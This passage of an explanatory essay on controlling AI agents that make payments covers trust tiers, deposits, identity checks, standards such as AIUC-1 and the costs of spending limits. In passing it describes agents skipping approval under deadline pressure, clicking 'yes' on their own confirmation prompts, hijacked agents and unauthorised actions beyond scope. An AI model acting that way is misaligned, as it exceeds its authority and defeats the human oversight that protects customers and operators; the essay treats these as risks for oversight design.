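| T0 | Reading public information | The agent's description of itself, available credentials and limits on how often it asks |
| T1 | Small, reversible payments | Signed instructions, a small refundable deposit and a minimum reputation before newcomers' caps rise |
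| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Fresh proof for each transaction, short-lived permissions and a deposit or insurance scaled to the worst-case loss |
| T3 | Safety-critical work | All of these, plus several sign-offs, human oversight and limits that nobody can override |

If an agent tries something above its current tier, the platform blocks the action until the agent passes the stronger checks. A good reputation can still help an agent win work or face fewer random audits, but it cannot replace proof at T2. Sharif's payment levels, by contrast, rise with the score.

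Hu and Rong present an argument and a design, but no experiment showing how much harm the tiers would prevent. They acknowledge that a proof can confirm that an agent followed its policy without showing that the policy was good. A hardware record that the invoice agent ran the approved code doesn't show whether the agent read the invoice correctly. A signed approval naming the supplier and the amount is more useful. If the payment system won't send money without one, the agent cannot skip approval at midnight, however urgent the deadline seems.

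Deposits address dishonest owners. Guarantees backed by deposits seemed to reduce cheating in the simulated GPT-4o market, although by an uncertain amount. For an owner who cares only about money, the rule is:

deposit × chance of getting caught > gain from cheating

If an agent could steal $5,000 with an 80 per cent chance of getting caught, its owner would need to deposit more than $6,250 for the theft to lose money on average. The deposit has to cover every task whose outcome is still unknown. The earlier agent did 200 jobs a day and could cheat for a week before anyone complained, so at $5,000 a job it could steal $7 million. Even a deposit of just $7 million would cost about $560,000 a year at 8 per cent interest, or roughly $7.70 per job.

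A deposit, like the threat of a lower score, may not deter a hijacker or a model that doesn't connect penalties with its own conduct. But it can compensate the victims if the rules send the money to them. Bank rules on collateral suggest treating a deposit cautiously if its value depends on the party that posted it. For example, a digital token issued by the agent's owner may become worthless when customers need it.

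### When nobody knows that an agent is involved

Everything so far assumes that the business can identify the agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that it often can't. An agent may act through the customer's own browser or phone and look to the business like an ordinary logged-in customer, in which case there may be no score to look up.

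When an agent identifies itself, Loosemore recommends checking who runs it and whether the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. The business should apply its own limits to every important action, whoever or whatever requests it. These include a spending cap, asking the customer to confirm again before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. The same cap would apply to an unknown agent and to a hijacked agent with an excellent record.

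Cash machines already work in a similar way. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Erik P points out that one bank's machine will give another bank's customer $200 on a Saturday after checking their card and PIN on the spot, and the banks settle up on Monday.

Loosemore finds the early evidence from payments promising but doesn't know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. A $200 cap is easy to state, but the equivalent for an agent that fills in a disability claim is less clear. Asking the customer to confirm can also fail if the question appears in a browser that the agent controls, because the agent could click "yes" itself. The request needs to reach the customer by a route that the agent cannot use.

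### Do current standards require tests at each level of stakes?

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes fairly close. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, included its text with the *Response to Consultation* it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. The standard requires outside experts to test an agent's use of tools at least every three months, looking for unauthorised actions and decisions beyond its intended scope. The certified firm must also define risk categories and grade their severity, and these guide the choice of tests.

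But the requirements set no minimum number of tests for each size of transaction. If a firm made large payments a separate category, the testers would have to cover them, but it could also pass with tests that mostly used small payments. The standard says that firms "should" set transaction caps, without saying how high, and only that they "may" require human approval for sensitive operations.

In the same response, the company recommends that a bank reassess an agent after any material change, including a change to its spending authority. That would at least make someone look again before the limit rose from $1,000 to $50,000. The company discloses a commercial interest in outside testing, but it also warns that relying on a few testers or methods could create "correlated false confidence". If a thousand agents pass the same flawed test, their limits will all be too high at once.

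Hood's draft standard relies on identity instead. An agent can qualify for financial transactions if its operator has, for example, proved control of a web domain or entered the agent in a public log. Agents without such proof can do little more than read documents unless they hold a further certificate. Proof of identity makes it easier to find out who was responsible for a loss, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle a large payment.

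Some commercial products combine scores with other controls. *September 2026* (2026), release notes from the automation software maker UiPath, describes settings that let a company require a minimum score before anyone publishes an agent, require escalation to a person, and cap the number of steps the agent takes. These caps prevent runaway activity, but an agent can still make a very large payment in a single step.

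### What limits cost

The most obvious drawback of limits is that they slow work down. If the invoice agent receives 1,000 invoices a month and 40 exceed its $5,000 limit, staff who spend 15 minutes on each will need ten hours. If the limit is $1,000 and 200 invoices exceed it, they will need 50 hours, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

People who have to approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them. Erik P notes that the Financial Stability Board's report describes real-time human monitoring of agents as impractical at scale. According to Holistic AI, AISI concluded after the July incident in its cybersecurity test that human vigilance had helped prevent worse outcomes but was not a reliable technical barrier.

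An operator can measure how often confirmation catches bad requests by occasionally planting some in the queue. If staff reject 80 per cent of the planted requests, confirmation cuts the upper bound in the earlier example from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and the limit for confirmed payments could rise from $5,000 to $25,000. If they reject only 15 per cent, the limit should rise to no more than about $5,900. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so even these limits could be too high. Staff would probably check more carefully if they were asked to confirm fewer actions, and only irreversible ones.

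Limits also favour established agents. If each test takes $20 of staff time, the 3,000 tests needed for a $50,000 limit cost $60,000. A large company can spread that over many customers, but a new one may not be able to afford it. Hu and Rong warn that large deposits could likewise concentrate the market among wealthy owners. Charging newcomers nothing would be worse, because a cheat could keep returning under new names. It might be fairer to let new agents draft large payments for a person to send, as suggested earlier for low-scoring agents, because this needs no large deposit.

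Limits may do the most harm in a crisis, when they tighten for everyone at once. A bank with $80 million of capital can lend $1 billion if it must hold 8 cents of capital for each dollar it lends. If the requirement rises to 10 cents in a recession, the same capital supports only $800 million of loans. When many banks cut lending together, sound borrowers lose credit too, and the recession may deepen. The Basel Committee reduces this effect by basing the default rate for each grade of borrower on a long-run average, but some of the effect remains because borrowers can still move to riskier grades as the economy weakens.

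Agents could cause a similar squeeze within hours. Suppose an outage lowers the limit for 1,000 agents from $5,000 to $1,000, and 500 payments an hour now need approval from staff who can handle 60. After eight hours, 3,520 payments are waiting, and some may be wages or orders for medical supplies. An attacker who knew that an outage lowers the limit might cause one.

The firm can reduce the damage by deciding beforehand which payments staff will handle first, and by lowering limits in stages instead of suspending every agent. It could also keep the limit at, say, $2,000 all year, so that an outage would require a smaller cut, but staff would then have more invoices to handle on ordinary days.
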